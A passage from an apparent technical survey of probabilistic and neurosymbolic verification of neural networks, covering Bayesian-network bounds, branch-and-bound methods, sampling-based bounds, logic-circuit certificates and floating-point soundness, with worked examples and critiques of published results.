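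PIE's bound is never lower than the bound from fixed boxes with the same samples and starting size. Batten and colleagues claim the same for GIE, but GIE's first box is larger than the fixed one and may fail verification where the fixed one passes.

They compared the methods on 50 images for each MNIST network and gave every method the same number of bound propagation runs per image. They also corrected the error in the earlier code and searched for the best fixed size. The last three columns show the average lower bound on P_safe, in percent. A network labelled 2 × 256 has two hidden layers of 256 neurons each.

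| Dataset and network | Perturbation ε | Accuracy | Fixed boxes | PIE | GIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 × 128 | 0.025 | 96 | 26.0 | 56.9 | 58.4 |
| MNIST, 1 × 256 | 0.025 | 94 | 22.0 | 50.0 | 51.2 |
| MNIST, 1 × 512 | 0.025 | 94 | 10.0 | 35.0 | 37.3 |
| MNIST, 2 × 50 | 0.01 | 96 | 58.6 | 67.3 | 71.8 |
| MNIST, 2 × 150 | 0.001 | 92 | 49.8 | 54.9 | 56.4 |
| MNIST, 2 × 256 | 0.001 | 92 | 72.0 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
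| MNIST, 2 × 512 | 0.001 | 82 | 22.0 | 22.0 | 26.1 |
| MNIST, 2 × 1024 | 0.001 | 68 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0 | 72 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 35.6 |

Enlarging the boxes more than doubled the bound on all three networks with one hidden layer. It made little difference on most of the deeper networks, and no method certified anything on the largest, which has about 1.9 million parameters. Computing the gradients added at most 3.3% to the running time.

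On the 1 × 256 network, 89% of the correctly classified images had a bound either above 99.9% or below 0.1%, a split that the averages do not show. For a few images in between, the bound depended heavily on the shape of the box. For one CIFAR-10 image, it rose from 36.5% to 97.8% when the gradient guided the expansion.

Two details limit what the table shows. The CIFAR-10 row lists a perturbation of 0, so it bounds the probability that a random network classifies the *unaltered* image correctly, and only the last three layers of that network have random weights. The six MNIST networks taken from the 2020 work have posteriors with standard deviations of only about 0.00001, so their weights hardly vary. The 2 × 50 and 2 × 150 networks, which Batten and colleagues trained themselves, are a better test because their posteriors are about 100 times as wide.

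### Estimates in place of an exact answer

For ordinary networks and small credal networks, an exact solver can show how loose a bound is. No such solver exists for Bayesian neural networks with continuous posteriors. Mixed-integer programming relies on each layer being linear once the signs of the neurons are known. When the weights also vary, each layer multiplies unknown weights by values that depend on earlier unknown weights, so the constraints become polynomial. Even a solver that could classify every setting of the weights as safe or unsafe would still have to integrate the posterior over an irregularly shaped region.

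Researchers therefore compare their bounds with estimates. Batten and colleagues drew 50 networks from each posterior, used IBP to check whether each network was robust on the whole input region, and took the share that passed as an estimate of P_safe. For most posteriors, this estimate was still above all the certified bounds.

The estimate uses 50 samples, so its standard error can be as large as seven percentage points. It also tends to be too low, because IBP can fail to prove that a robust network is robust. The gap between a bound and the estimate is therefore only a rough measure of how loose the bound is.

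When the posterior is a finite collection of sampled networks, P_safe can in principle be computed exactly by checking each network with a complete verifier and adding up the probabilities of those that pass.

### Splitting the input space

When the inputs are random and the weights fixed, branch-and-bound can narrow the interval for a probability until it settles the question. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, consider requirements on one or more probabilities. One example is a fairness rule for a network that approves loans, which requires

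P(approved | disadvantaged) / P(approved | advantaged) ≥ 0.8

Each conditional probability is a ratio of two ordinary probabilities, so the rule involves four probabilities. The algorithm computes lower and upper bounds on each and combines them with interval arithmetic. If the result doesn't show whether the rule holds, the algorithm tightens the bounds and tries again.

To bound a single probability, the algorithm starts with the interval [0, 1] and one box that contains all possible inputs. It then repeats these steps:

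1. Select the unsettled boxes with the highest probabilities.
2. Bound the network's output on each box with a method such as CROWN.
3. If every input in a box meets the condition, add the box's probability to the lower bound. If none does, subtract its probability from the upper bound.
4. Split the remaining boxes and continue.

This algorithm has to measure how common violations are, whereas an ordinary verifier can stop as soon as it finds one. Both bounds are sound at every step because the settled boxes don't overlap and neither bound relies on assumptions about the rest.

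The clipping network from earlier, y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), shows how the interval narrows. Let x be uniformly distributed between −1 and 5. The output is at least 0.4 when x is at least 0.4, which has probability 4.6/6, or about 0.767. With linear bounds and repeated halving, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

| Splits | Newly settled values of x | Bounds on the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | [0, 1] |
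| 1 | 2 to 5, all meet the condition | [0.5, 1] |
| 2 | 0.5 to 2, all meet it | [0.75, 1] |
| 3 | −1 to −0.25, none meets it | [0.75, 0.875] |
| 4 | −0.25 to 0.125, none meets it | [0.75, 0.8125] |

Two splits are enough to prove that the probability is at least 0.7. But if the requirement were exactly 4.6/6, the algorithm would never finish, as in the alarm example.

Boetius and colleagues prove that their algorithm is sound. They also prove that it is complete under what they call mildly restrictive conditions, if it uses suitable rules for choosing splits. The simplest rule splits the longest side of a box. Another uses interval arithmetic to estimate which split would improve the bounds most. This second rule works better in practice but is harder to analyse, so they also alternate the two.

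The method needs a formula for the probability of any box. Such formulas exist for many distributions, including independent variables, mixtures and Bayesian networks. The problem is #P-hard even for uniformly distributed inputs, so some instances will take impractically long.

The first version of *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) reports that its algorithm took under 10 seconds on fairness problems that FairSquare, an earlier sound verifier, could not solve in 15 minutes. On a robustness problem for the ACAS Xu networks, which have only five inputs, it took 18 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for SpaceScanner. To find the limits of their method, Boetius and colleagues also created a harder fairness benchmark, MiniACSIncome, in which the number of inputs gradually increases.

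The number of inputs matters because the algorithm has to cover the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable inputs with small boxes. Splitting each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST image once would produce 2^784 boxes, or about 10^236. A good splitting rule avoids most of these boxes, but many pixels may affect the output at once.

### Splitting on neuron signs

*BaB-prob* instead splits on the signs of neurons' inputs, as leading verifiers do for worst-case problems. Each branch has a list of conditions, such as "the input to this neuron is not negative". The algorithm bounds the probability that a random input both meets a branch's conditions and gives an acceptable output. It then adds the bounds for all branches to bound the overall probability of an acceptable output.

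For each branch, linear functions of the network's input lie below and above the network's output and each neuron's input. If the unfavourable functions satisfy every condition at a given network input, that input certainly belongs to the branch and gives an acceptable output. The total probability of such inputs is a lower bound on the probability that an input belongs to the branch and gives an acceptable output. Using the favourable functions instead gives an upper bound.

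On the clipping network, linear bounds give [0.3, 1] before any splitting. An earlier method, PROVEN, stops at this stage, so it is sound but incomplete. BaB-prob can then split on the sign of x − 1. If x is at least 1, the linear bounds give y = 1 exactly. If x is below 1, the second neuron is inactive, but the first may have either sign. Together the two branches give [0.767, 0.92]. Splitting the second branch on the sign of x makes the network linear in every branch, so after two splits both bounds equal the exact answer, 4.6/6. Input splitting only approaches this value.

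BaB-prob is complete for ReLU networks because, as with sign splitting in worst-case verification, the linear functions equal the network's output and the bounds coincide once every sign is fixed. This assumes that the algorithm can compute the probabilities exactly. The region for a branch is generally bounded by many slanted planes rather than being a box. Even for a Gaussian input, there is usually no formula for the region's probability, so software has to estimate it numerically. For other distributions, *BaB-prob* suggests numerical integration or random sampling. If the inputs are unbounded, the linear bounds apply only within a region that contains a share 1 − δ of the probability, so the remaining δ must also be accounted for.

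To choose the next split, BaB-prob takes the branch with the widest gap between its probability bounds. For each neuron, it then estimates how wide that gap could remain after a split on the neuron's sign. The estimate is the probability that the linear bounds leave the neuron's sign uncertain for a random input, so a low value suggests a smaller remaining gap. This takes less computation than finding the exact remaining gap for every neuron.

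| | Boetius and colleagues | BaB-prob |
|---|---|---|
| Splits on | input values | signs of neurons |
| Probability of each piece | exact formula for many distributions | usually needs numerical estimation |
| Soundness | proved | proved, if the probabilities are exact |
| Completeness | proved under mild conditions | proved for ReLU networks, if the probabilities are exact |
| Tested on | fairness problems and ACAS Xu | untrained networks, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and competition benchmarks |

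*BaB-prob* reports better results than earlier methods on problems with a medium or large number of inputs (MNIST images have 784 and CIFAR-10 images have 3,072). It does not claim an advantage on problems with only a few inputs, where splitting the inputs directly is practical and the probabilities of the resulting pieces are easier to compute.

### Bounds estimated from samples

Randomness can also come from the verifier. PT-LiRPA (2025) uses sampling to tighten linear bounds of the kind used by CROWN. It runs random inputs through the network and uses the values that occur to set limits on each neuron's input, instead of computing those limits by bound propagation. The resulting limits are narrower, which tightens the bounds on the output. In the reported comparisons, it certified perturbations up to 3.31 and 2.26 times as large as earlier methods did, with at least 99% confidence.

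Wicker and colleagues' algorithm for Bayesian neural networks samples boxes and then proves that each one is safe. PT-LiRPA, by contrast, uses the sampled limits in place of proved ones, and the range of a finite sample is only an inner bound on the true range.

An upper limit estimated from random samples can miss some inputs that exceed it, and a single such input is enough for an attacker. If the limit is the largest of n random values, the chance that more than 1% of all inputs exceed it is at most 0.99^n. With 459 samples, this chance is below 1%, so a user can be 99% confident that no more than 1% of inputs exceed the limit.

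Suppose x is uniformly distributed between −1 and 5, and a neuron computes ReLU(x − 4.99). The neuron is active for one input in 600, so 300 random inputs would all miss the active region about 61% of the time. A verifier that relied on those samples would then treat the neuron's output as always zero. If the next layer multiplied that output by −1,000, the true result could be up to 10 below the verifier's lower bound.

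PT-LiRPA's 99% also means something different from a bound on P_safe. A sound proof that P_safe is at least 0.99 is certain, and up to 1% of randomly drawn networks may fail. With PT-LiRPA, the network is fixed, and the 1% is the chance that the verifier's answer is wrong. The chance of at least one wrong answer can grow as more images are checked. If 200 images were certified independently and each certificate had exactly a 99% chance of being correct, the chance that all 200 were correct would be about 13%. With a sound verifier, all the certificates would be correct regardless of the number of images.

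## Neural networks joined to probabilistic reasoning, from 2020

Some systems divide a task between neural networks and explicit rules. The networks take raw data, such as a camera image, and output the probabilities of simple facts. A graphical model or logical circuit then combines these into the probability of an answer. To verify such a system, a verifier has to propagate bounds through both parts. Methods for neural networks can supply an interval for each fact's probability, but the rules may be as hard to analyse as a credal network.

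### A certificate for Markov logic networks

Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines*, considered neural networks that feed a Markov logic network, a Markov network built from weighted logical rules. Each world, a complete assignment of true or false to the facts, has a weight. If a neural network gives a fact probability p, the weight of every world in which the fact is true is multiplied by the fact's odds, p/(1 − p). Each rule reduces the weight of the worlds that break it, or sets their weight to zero if the rule has no exceptions.

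Suppose one network detects cats, another detects animals, and a rule without exceptions says that every cat is an animal. An attacker alters a picture of an empty street so that the cat network outputs 0.8, but the animal network still outputs 0.1. The odds are 4 and 1/9. The world with neither a cat nor an animal has weight 1, the world with an animal but no cat has weight 1/9, and the world with both has weight 4/9. The probability of a cat is therefore

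(4/9) / (1 + 1/9 + 4/9) = 2/7, or about 0.29

and the attack fails. To push this above one half, the attacker would have to raise the cat network's output above 10/11 or fool the animal network too.

The numerator, Z₁, is the total weight of the worlds in which the answer is true, and the denominator, Z₂, is the total weight of all worlds. Both are known as partition functions. If each network's output can vary within an interval, the extremes of Z₁/Z₂ occur at corners, but 25 networks already give 2^25 (about 34 million) corners. The certificate avoids this search by letting Z₁ and Z₂ use different network outputs. Let εᵢ be the change in the log-odds of network i for Z₁, and ε′ᵢ the change for Z₂. For any numbers λᵢ, the logarithm of the answer's probability is at most

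max [ln Z₁(ε) + Σ λᵢεᵢ] − min [ln Z₂(ε′) + Σ λᵢε′ᵢ]

In the real system ε and ε′ are equal, so the terms with λ cancel. Every choice of λ therefore gives a sound upper bound, and the algorithm tries many and keeps the lowest bound. It uses only values of λᵢ that are at least 0 or at most −1. The derivative of ln Z with respect to the log-odds is between 0 and 1, so for these values each bracket is monotonic in εᵢ and its extremes are at known endpoints of the intervals.

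In the cat example, let the cat network's output range from 0.2 to 0.8. With λ = 0, the bound combines the largest Z₁ with the smallest Z₂ and gives 0.39. With λ = −1, it gives 2/7, the exact maximum.

The formulas in the 2020 paper add ε to the probability itself, not to its log-odds. On that scale, ln Z can rise more than four times as fast as ε, and the rule for λ ≤ −1 no longer holds. In the cat example, the rule would return an upper bound of 0.03, about a ninth of the true maximum. The method is sound if the software works in log-odds or uses only λ ≥ 0.

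### What the exact oracle costs

For each λ, the algorithm needs one value of Z₁ and one of Z₂. Yang and colleagues assume an oracle that computes both exactly, although this is #P-hard in general. They suggest keeping the treewidth low, writing rules that allow exact calculation, or using approximate inference. Approximate inference keeps the guarantee only if it is known never to underestimate Z₁ or overestimate Z₂.

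No other certificate could avoid this difficulty entirely. Yang and colleagues prove that a program for deciding robustness could be called repeatedly to estimate the probability itself to within a relative error of ε, with the number of calls proportional to 1/ε². Checking robustness is therefore at least as hard as ordinary inference.

They also offer bounds that they describe as tight for Bayesian networks in which every variable has two parents and the graph is a tree. At each node, their procedure finds the point where the probability stops changing with either parent, and treats it as a minimum or maximum. But the probability is linear in each parent separately, so this point is a saddle. On the warning light, with each sensor's probability between 0.4 and 0.6, the procedure gives a minimum of 0.5, but the true minimum is 0.484. Checking the four corners, as the 2U algorithm did in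 1998, gives the right answer.

### Tests with primates and stock prices

For their main experiment, Yang and colleagues trained 25 networks to recognise 18 kinds of primate and seven larger groups, such as apes and monkeys. The rules specify which groups contain which animals and which classes exclude each other.

They bounded each network's output by randomised smoothing, which averages the output over many copies of the image with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. If the average is p, then after any change to the image of Euclidean length C it stays between

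Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − C/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + C/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An output of 0.9 cannot fall below 0.61 if C = σ, but it can fall to 0.24 if C = 2σ. In practice the average has to come from a finite sample, so this bound holds only with high probability.

The table gives the share of predictions that they certified as correct, with σ = 0.25.

| Size of change C | Networks attacked | With rules | Without rules |
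|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10% | 85.0% | 53.1% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 60.3% | 52.4% |
| 0.50 | 10% | 76.2% | 20.2% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 34.2% | 20.0% |

The rules seem to help a great deal when most networks are not attacked, but the design of the test weakens this evidence. The altered image reaches only the attacked networks, and the others see the original. If all 25 networks read the same camera image, an attacker who changed it would affect every one.

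The figures also conflict. In the first row, Yang and colleagues certified that 95.0% of predictions would not change, including 10% that were wrong. A prediction that is wrong under every allowed change is also wrong when nothing changes, so the error rate without an attack should be at least 10%, but they report 3.9%. Either the two figures describe different sets of predictions or some of the bounds are invalid.

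A second experiment extracted stock prices from news articles and checked them against rules, for example that a price reported as falling must be lower than the previous day's. This experiment changed the outputs of all the networks directly, so it tested only the reasoning step. When each network's confidence in its top choice could drop by 0.5, the certified share was 100% with rules and 94.7% without. When it could drop by 0.9, the certified share was 58.8% with rules and 38.4% without.

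### Weighted model counting and a driving rule

If the rules have no exceptions, a logical circuit can replace the Markov network. Manginas and colleagues use this approach for the dashcam system described earlier, which has one network for detecting objects and another for choosing actions. The rules are that the car must brake if there is a red light or another car in front, and that it must always either accelerate or brake, but not both.

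The probability that the rules hold is a weighted model count. For a logical formula φ whose variables are independently true with known probabilities, this is

WMC(φ) = Σ Π p(v) · Π (1 − p(v))

The sum runs over all worlds that satisfy φ. In each world, the first product covers the true variables and the second covers the false ones. Four variables give 16 worlds, five of which satisfy the driving rules. The car brakes in four of these, one for each combination of light and traffic, and accelerates on a clear road in the fifth.

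Let a and b be the probabilities of accelerating and braking, r that of a red light and c that of a car in front. The action network's two outputs always sum to one, so they describe a single choice and not two independent variables. Adding up the five worlds gives

p = (1 − c)(1 − r)a + b

With a = 0.3, b = 0.7, r = 0.6 and c = 0.8, the rules hold with probability 0.724. The general formula treats accelerating and braking as independent, so it assigns a probability of 0.42 to the car doing both or neither. It would give 0.497 for the rules, and the image would fall short of the required 0.5.

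When the four outputs are known only to lie in intervals, each corner of the box formed by those intervals needs its own weighted model count. The NP^#P-hardness result mentioned earlier comes from the first version of the work. The published version, *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025), proves that a decision version of the problem is NP^PP-complete, as is inference in credal networks. NP^#P and NP^PP are the same class, so the published version's new contribution is the proof that the decision problem belongs to that class.

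### Intervals through the network and the circuit

Manginas and colleagues avoid the search over corners by treating the whole system as one graph. They compile the rules into an arithmetic circuit, connect the networks' outputs to its inputs, and save the result in ONNX, a standard file format that neural network verifiers can read. A verifier can then run IBP from the pixels to the final probability in a single pass. If the lower bound on that probability is above 0.5, the image is certified.

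Suppose IBP has placed a in [0.1, 0.4], b in [0.6, 0.9], r in [0.3, 0.4] and c in [0.1, 0.2]. The circuit's steps are then:

1. 1 − c lies in [0.8, 0.9] and 1 − r in [0.6, 0.7].
2. Their product, the probability of a clear road, lies in [0.48, 0.63].
3. Multiplying by a gives [0.048, 0.252].
4. Adding b gives [0.648, 1.152].

The image passes, but the upper end is an impossible probability. It comes from combining a = 0.4 with b = 0.9, even though a and b must sum to one.

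An exact solver would return the same interval if it knew only the limits on each variable. Every variable occurs once in the formula, so interval arithmetic is already exact over the box. What is missing is the equation a + b = 1. Substituting b = 1 − a gives

p = 1 − a(1 − (1 − c)(1 − r))

and interval arithmetic on this version gives [0.792, 0.963], the exact range for outputs that satisfy the equation. If the required probability were 0.7, the first formula would fail to certify the image and the second would succeed, at no extra cost.

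Even then, the bounds would still be somewhat loose, because intervals don't capture the dependence between outputs that come from the same image. Linear bounds like those used by CROWN could preserve part of this dependence, and Manginas and colleagues name tighter propagation methods as future work.

### Digit sums: IBP against Gurobi

Manginas and colleagues measured what IBP loses in the circuit, using a task whose rules can grow while the network stays the same. The system reads several handwritten digits and outputs a probability for each possible sum. The network recognises single digits with 98% accuracy. Each digit has ten output probabilities, so five digits give 50 uncertain quantities and 2^50 (about 10^15) corners.

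They compared IBP throughout with a hybrid method that used IBP for the network and then gave the circuit's polynomial to Gurobi for exact bounds. The table shows the results when each pixel could change by 0.001. The bounds are on the probability of the correct sum, averaged over the test set.

| Digits | Bounds, IBP throughout | Bounds, IBP then Gurobi | Certified, IBP throughout | Certified, IBP then Gurobi |
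|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.871 to 0.982 | 0.871 to 0.981 | 90.60% | 90.60% |
| 3 | 0.815 to 0.974 | 0.815 to 0.972 | 86.11% | 86.17% |
| 4 | 0.763 to 0.965 | 0.764 to 0.962 | 81.21% | 81.33% |
| 5 | 0.716 to 0.958 | 0.731 to 0.928 | 76.67% | 78.31% |

The five-digit test set has 2,000 sums, so Gurobi certified about 33 more than IBP did. It used far more computation, running on up to 1,024 threads while IBP used one. For changes of 0.01, Gurobi verified no five-digit sums in 72 hours. For changes of 0.001, it finished fewer than 5% of the six-digit sums in that time.

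These results support using IBP on the circuit, but they do not compare IBP with exact verification of the whole system. Gurobi started from IBP's bounds on the network, so any looseness in those bounds affected both methods equally. As Manginas and colleagues describe the problem, Gurobi also had only separate bounds on each output, which would allow solutions in which the digit probabilities do not sum to one.

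With 98% accuracy per digit, the network should read all five digits correctly about 90% of the time. IBP certified 76.67%, about 14 percentage points lower, and Gurobi closed less than two points of that gap. The remaining sums may change under attack, or IBP's bounds on the network may be too loose to certify them. Determining which would require an exact verifier for the network.

The third method in the comparison, an exact verifier called Marabou, could in principle have settled this. But it did not support softmax, the function that turns a network's final scores into probabilities, so Manginas and colleagues ran it only on the digit network. It took an average of 314 seconds per image over 100 images, several orders of magnitude longer than IBP took for the complete task. However, this result covers only one solver on one part of the problem. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN settled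 properties of many larger networks under shorter time limits.

### Driving images

From real dashcam footage, Manginas and colleagues kept only the frames that followed the driving rules, leaving 3,143 colour images of 240 × 320 pixels. They trained two six-layer networks, an object detector and an action selector, on 80% of these images. On the rest, the detector was 97.2% accurate and the selector 96.3%. The circuit in this test is tiny, and the hybrid method with Gurobi gave almost the same results as IBP.

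| Largest change per pixel value | Certified | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.82% | 0.091 s |
| 0.00005 | 92.68% | 0.092 s |
| 0.0001 | 82.64% | 0.091 s |
| 0.0005 | 6.21% | 0.092 s |
| 0.001 | 0.00% | 0.092 s |

IBP takes the same time whatever the size of the change, because it always makes one pass. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the smallest possible difference between two ordinary 8-bit images is 1/255, or about 0.004, and even the largest change in the table is a quarter of that. Networks trained to be easy to verify would probably do better, and Manginas and colleagues suggest training such networks as a next step.

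The certified property is also limited because it compares the two networks' outputs only with each other, not with the road. If the detector misses a real red light and the car accelerates, the formula gives a probability close to one. A certificate therefore rules out the car accelerating when the detector reports a red light, but it does not prove that the car will stop at red lights.

### Formulas that no compiler can handle

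The single pass requires compiled rules, and the rules of some familiar problems currently can't be compiled. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) gives the example of a 9 × 9 Sudoku. Its rules amount to 810 statements that two cells differ, yet no existing exact compiler can turn them into a usable circuit.

The most common response is to compute each rule's probability separately and multiply the results. For three cells that each contain 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, the chance that all three differ is 2/9 (about 0.22), but multiplying the three pairwise probabilities gives (2/3)³ (about 0.30). The product is too high here and can be too low for other formulas, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound and cannot support a certificate.

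The 2026 paper develops a more accurate alternative, which stores the table of allowed grids in a compressed, approximate form. Some versions limit the total error, measured as the square root of the summed squared errors over all entries, to a chosen ε. The squares of the probabilities in any distribution sum to at most one, so the final answer is wrong by at most ε, whatever the networks output. This margin is sound in theory, but it is useless for a probability if it is 1 or more. The full Sudoku table has about 6.67 × 10^21 valid grids, so its size on the same measure is about 8 × 10^10. The compression would have to be accurate to about one part in 10^11 before the guarantee ruled out any value of the probability.

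### ApproxDPNL: stopping a search early

*DPNL* (Valentin, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) avoids compilation. Its algorithm assigns values to the facts one at a time, and after each assignment it uses an "oracle" to check whether the answer is already settled. The oracle can be the ordinary program that applies the rules. If the program finishes without needing an unassigned fact, its result holds for every way of completing the assignment. Otherwise, the algorithm splits on another fact.

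The approximate version, ApproxDPNL, keeps two running totals. The lower bound is the probability of all the cases known to give the answer. The upper bound is one minus the probability of all the cases known not to give it. Boetius and colleagues had tightened bounds in the same way by splitting boxes of inputs. With the driving rules and the earlier values a = 0.3, b = 0.7, r = 0.6 and c = 0.8, the search runs as follows:

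| Case settled | Its probability | Bounds on p |
|---|---|---|
| none | | [0, 1] |
| brake: rules hold | 0.7 | [0.7, 1] |
| accelerate, car in front: rules broken | 0.24 | [0.7, 0.76] |
| accelerate, no car, red light: rules broken | 0.036 | [0.7, 0.724] |
| accelerate, no car, no red light: rules hold | 0.024 | [0.724, 0.724] |

The interval is sound after every row, so the search can stop whenever it is narrow enough or time runs out. To guarantee an absolute error of at most ε, the algorithm stops when the interval is no wider than 2ε and returns the midpoint. For a relative error, it stops when the upper bound is at most (1 + ε)² times the lower one and returns their geometric mean. If the oracle often returns "unknown", the search takes longer, but the bounds remain sound.

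Valentin and colleagues used these probabilities to train neural networks. One task was to add two numbers given as images of handwritten digits. For four-digit numbers, exact search took 6.1 seconds per example and the trained system was 83.2% accurate. Stopping the search early cut the time to 0.27 seconds, with 82.7% accuracy. DeepProbLog, an established system that compiles the formula first, could not finish with three-digit numbers. For eight-digit numbers, only the version of Valentin and colleagues' system with a time limit finished. Its accuracy averaged 72.3% but varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points. A-NeSI, a faster method that trains a network to approximate the reasoning and gives no bounds, averaged 70.2% with a standard deviation of 2.5 points.

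When the task was to decide whether a 9 × 9 Sudoku grid of digit images was valid, exact search timed out. Stopping the search early gave 75.7% accuracy, compared with 72.3% for A-NeSI. These figures measure how well the networks learned. Verification depends on how narrow the intervals were when the search stopped, which accuracy does not show.

ApproxDPNL's interval also applies to only one input, because the method starts from fixed network outputs. As with Leisink and Kappen's algorithm, the interval's width comes from unfinished computation, not uncertainty about the model. The method could be extended to altered inputs by replacing each probability in the running totals with the lower end of its interval. In the driving example with a in [0.1, 0.4] and b in [0.6, 0.9], settling the braking case alone would prove that p is at least 0.6 for every allowed image. Settling all four cases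 would give [0.648, 0.966], whose upper end is much tighter than the 1.152 from the compiled formula.

### Praline: bounds when correlations are unknown

Weighted model counting multiplies the probabilities of different facts, which is correct only if the facts are independent. Facts that come from the same image or the same patient often are not. Wang, Halalingaiah and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Inference for Datalog with Correlated Inputs*, present Praline, a system that handles correlated facts. Its programs are written in Datalog, a language of facts and if-then rules. The user states the probability of each fact and whatever is known about the correlations, and Praline finds the lowest and highest probabilities of the answer consistent with this information.

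One of their examples asks whether a path leads from point 1 to point 7 in a network of uncertain links. Every path starts with the link from 1 to 2, which exists with probability 0.6. From there, one route continues through point 5 and the other through point 6. The links from 2 to 5 and from 2 to 6 each exist with probability 0.6, and the final links to 7 exist with probabilities 0.7 and 0.8. If q is the probability that the links from 2 to 5 and from 2 to 6 both exist, then the probability of a path is

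0.6 × (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.7 × 0.8 × q) = 0.54 − 0.336q

The user does not know q, but does know how each of these two links depends on a third, from 1 to 4. The third link exists with probability 0.6, and when it does, the other two exist with probabilities 0.8 and 0.83. Given these figures, q must lie between 0.378 and 0.582, so the probability of a path lies between 0.344 and 0.413. Praline's published range, [0.34, 0.42], is this range with the ends rounded outwards. Assuming independence would give q = 0.36 and a path probability of 0.419, just outside the true range.

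The error can be much larger, as in a simplified medical example where an abnormal heart trace and a raised blood marker are each rare but usually occur together in patients with chest pain. Assuming independence gives a 0.07% probability of heart disease, but the stated facts imply a probability between 1.5% and 2.1%.

Praline finds these ranges by introducing an unknown for every combination of correlated facts, so three correlated links need eight. The stated probabilities become linear constraints on the unknowns. The answer is generally a polynomial in them, because it multiplies probabilities from separate groups of facts, and minimising and maximising it exactly is slow for large programs. A faster version works in three steps:

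1. Determine which pairs of facts are positively correlated, negatively correlated or independent, by solving smaller optimisation problems.
2. Propagate sound bounds from the facts to the answer, using these correlation types.
3. Refine the bounds until each end is within a chosen distance δ of the exact one.

The correlation types tighten the bounds computed in the second step. In the path example, the two complete routes have probabilities 0.252 and 0.288. If nothing is known about how they are related, the probability that at least one exists can range from 0.288 to 0.54. Because they are positively correlated, this probability cannot exceed its value under independence, so the upper bound falls to 0.467. The third step then narrows the bounds to the exact range. Wang, Halalingaiah and colleagues tested Praline on 30 programs, some with hundreds of thousands of facts, including analyses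 of whether software leaks secrets through its power consumption.

The same reasoning applies to the driving rules. With a = 0.3, b = 0.7, r = 0.6 and c = 0.8, the probability that the rules hold is 0.724 if the two networks' outputs are independent, but can be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9 if they may be correlated in any way. When the outputs vary over the earlier intervals, still with a + b = 1, dropping the independence assumption widens the range from [0.792, 0.963] to [0.6, 1]. The image would still pass the 0.5 threshold, because the probability of braking alone is at least 0.6.

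## Rounding errors and machine-checked certificates

The soundness proofs described so far assume exact arithmetic. Computers use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, so they round the result of almost every operation. Float32 keeps 24 binary digits (about seven decimal digits), and double precision keeps 53 (about 16). Rounding affects both the verifier's calculation and the model when it runs, and an error in either can invalidate the robustness guarantee.

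### The order of additions

In float32, the sum of 100,000,000, −100,000,000 and 1 depends on the order of addition. Adding the first two gives 0, and adding 1 then gives 1. Adding the last two first should give −99,999,999, but float32 numbers of this size are 8 apart, so the computer rounds the result to −100,000,000. Adding 100,000,000 then gives 0.

Interval arithmetic usually guards against rounding errors with outward rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The interval then always contains the exact result, but it may not contain the program's result. For example, a verifier that adds in the first order never needs to round and gets [1, 1], while a program that adds in the second order returns 0. Extra precision doesn't help, because a verifier using double precision would get [1, 1] in either order.

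*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász et al., 2025) distinguishes theoretical from practical soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the network's output in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if they contain the deployed program's output. Szász and colleagues proved that interval analysis can be theoretically sound without being practically sound. They also tested several well-known verifiers on networks built to detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and behave differently in each setting. All the verifiers were vulnerable. A neuron that computes the sum above could serve as such a detector because it outputs 1 in one order and 0 in the other, and later layers can use this difference to change the prediction.

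Interval propagation with outward rounding is practically sound if it repeats the program's operations in the same order and number format. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so if two inputs lie in their intervals, the program's rounded sum lies between the rounded-down sum of the lower ends and the rounded-up sum of the upper ends. The same holds for the other operations, so the intervals contain the program's values at every step. In the example, computing float32 intervals in the second order gives [0, 8], which contains both the program's 0 and the exact 1.

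Users often can't meet this condition because they don't know the order. *TAO* (2025) explains that results can vary with how hardware schedules additions and software merges operations. Tools such as FPRev can recover the order a particular system uses. Alternatively, users can apply a bound that holds for every order. The error in a sum of n numbers is at most about (n − 1)u times the sum of their absolute values, where u is 2⁻²⁴ for float32. Here the bound is about 24, so the computed sum lies between about −23 and 25 in any order.

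### False certificates from an exact certifier

A certifier that computes in exact fractions makes no rounding errors, but the network it checks still does. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested a certifier of this kind that has a machine-checked proof of correctness. For each rival class, it uses a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the predicted class's margin over that rival can change as the input changes. If every margin exceeds its Lipschitz constant times ε, no input change of length ε can alter the prediction in exact arithmetic.

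Murray found false certificates for all three of the certifier's original float32 networks, but only for values of ε between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the usual values, such as 0.3 for handwritten digits, a search among ordinary images found none.

Murray then altered the digit network by adding 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the output layer. These changes almost cancel in exact arithmetic, but they make the rounding errors about a million times larger, for the same reason as in the three-number sum. Accuracy barely changed, from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, the search found an allowed image that the network classified differently. The same alteration produced false certificates for at least 2.5% of the certified images on Fashion MNIST and 7.9% on CIFAR-10.

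Murray requires a larger margin, increased by a bound on how far rounding can move the outputs for any input within ε of the original. The new certifier rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted and took milliseconds per input. It lost few valid certificates, except on CIFAR-10. The standard float32 version of ERAN, another verifier that accounts for floating-point execution, certified almost nothing on four of five image networks. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, a proof assistant, but ran the tests with a separate, unverified Python program.

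### Solver tolerances

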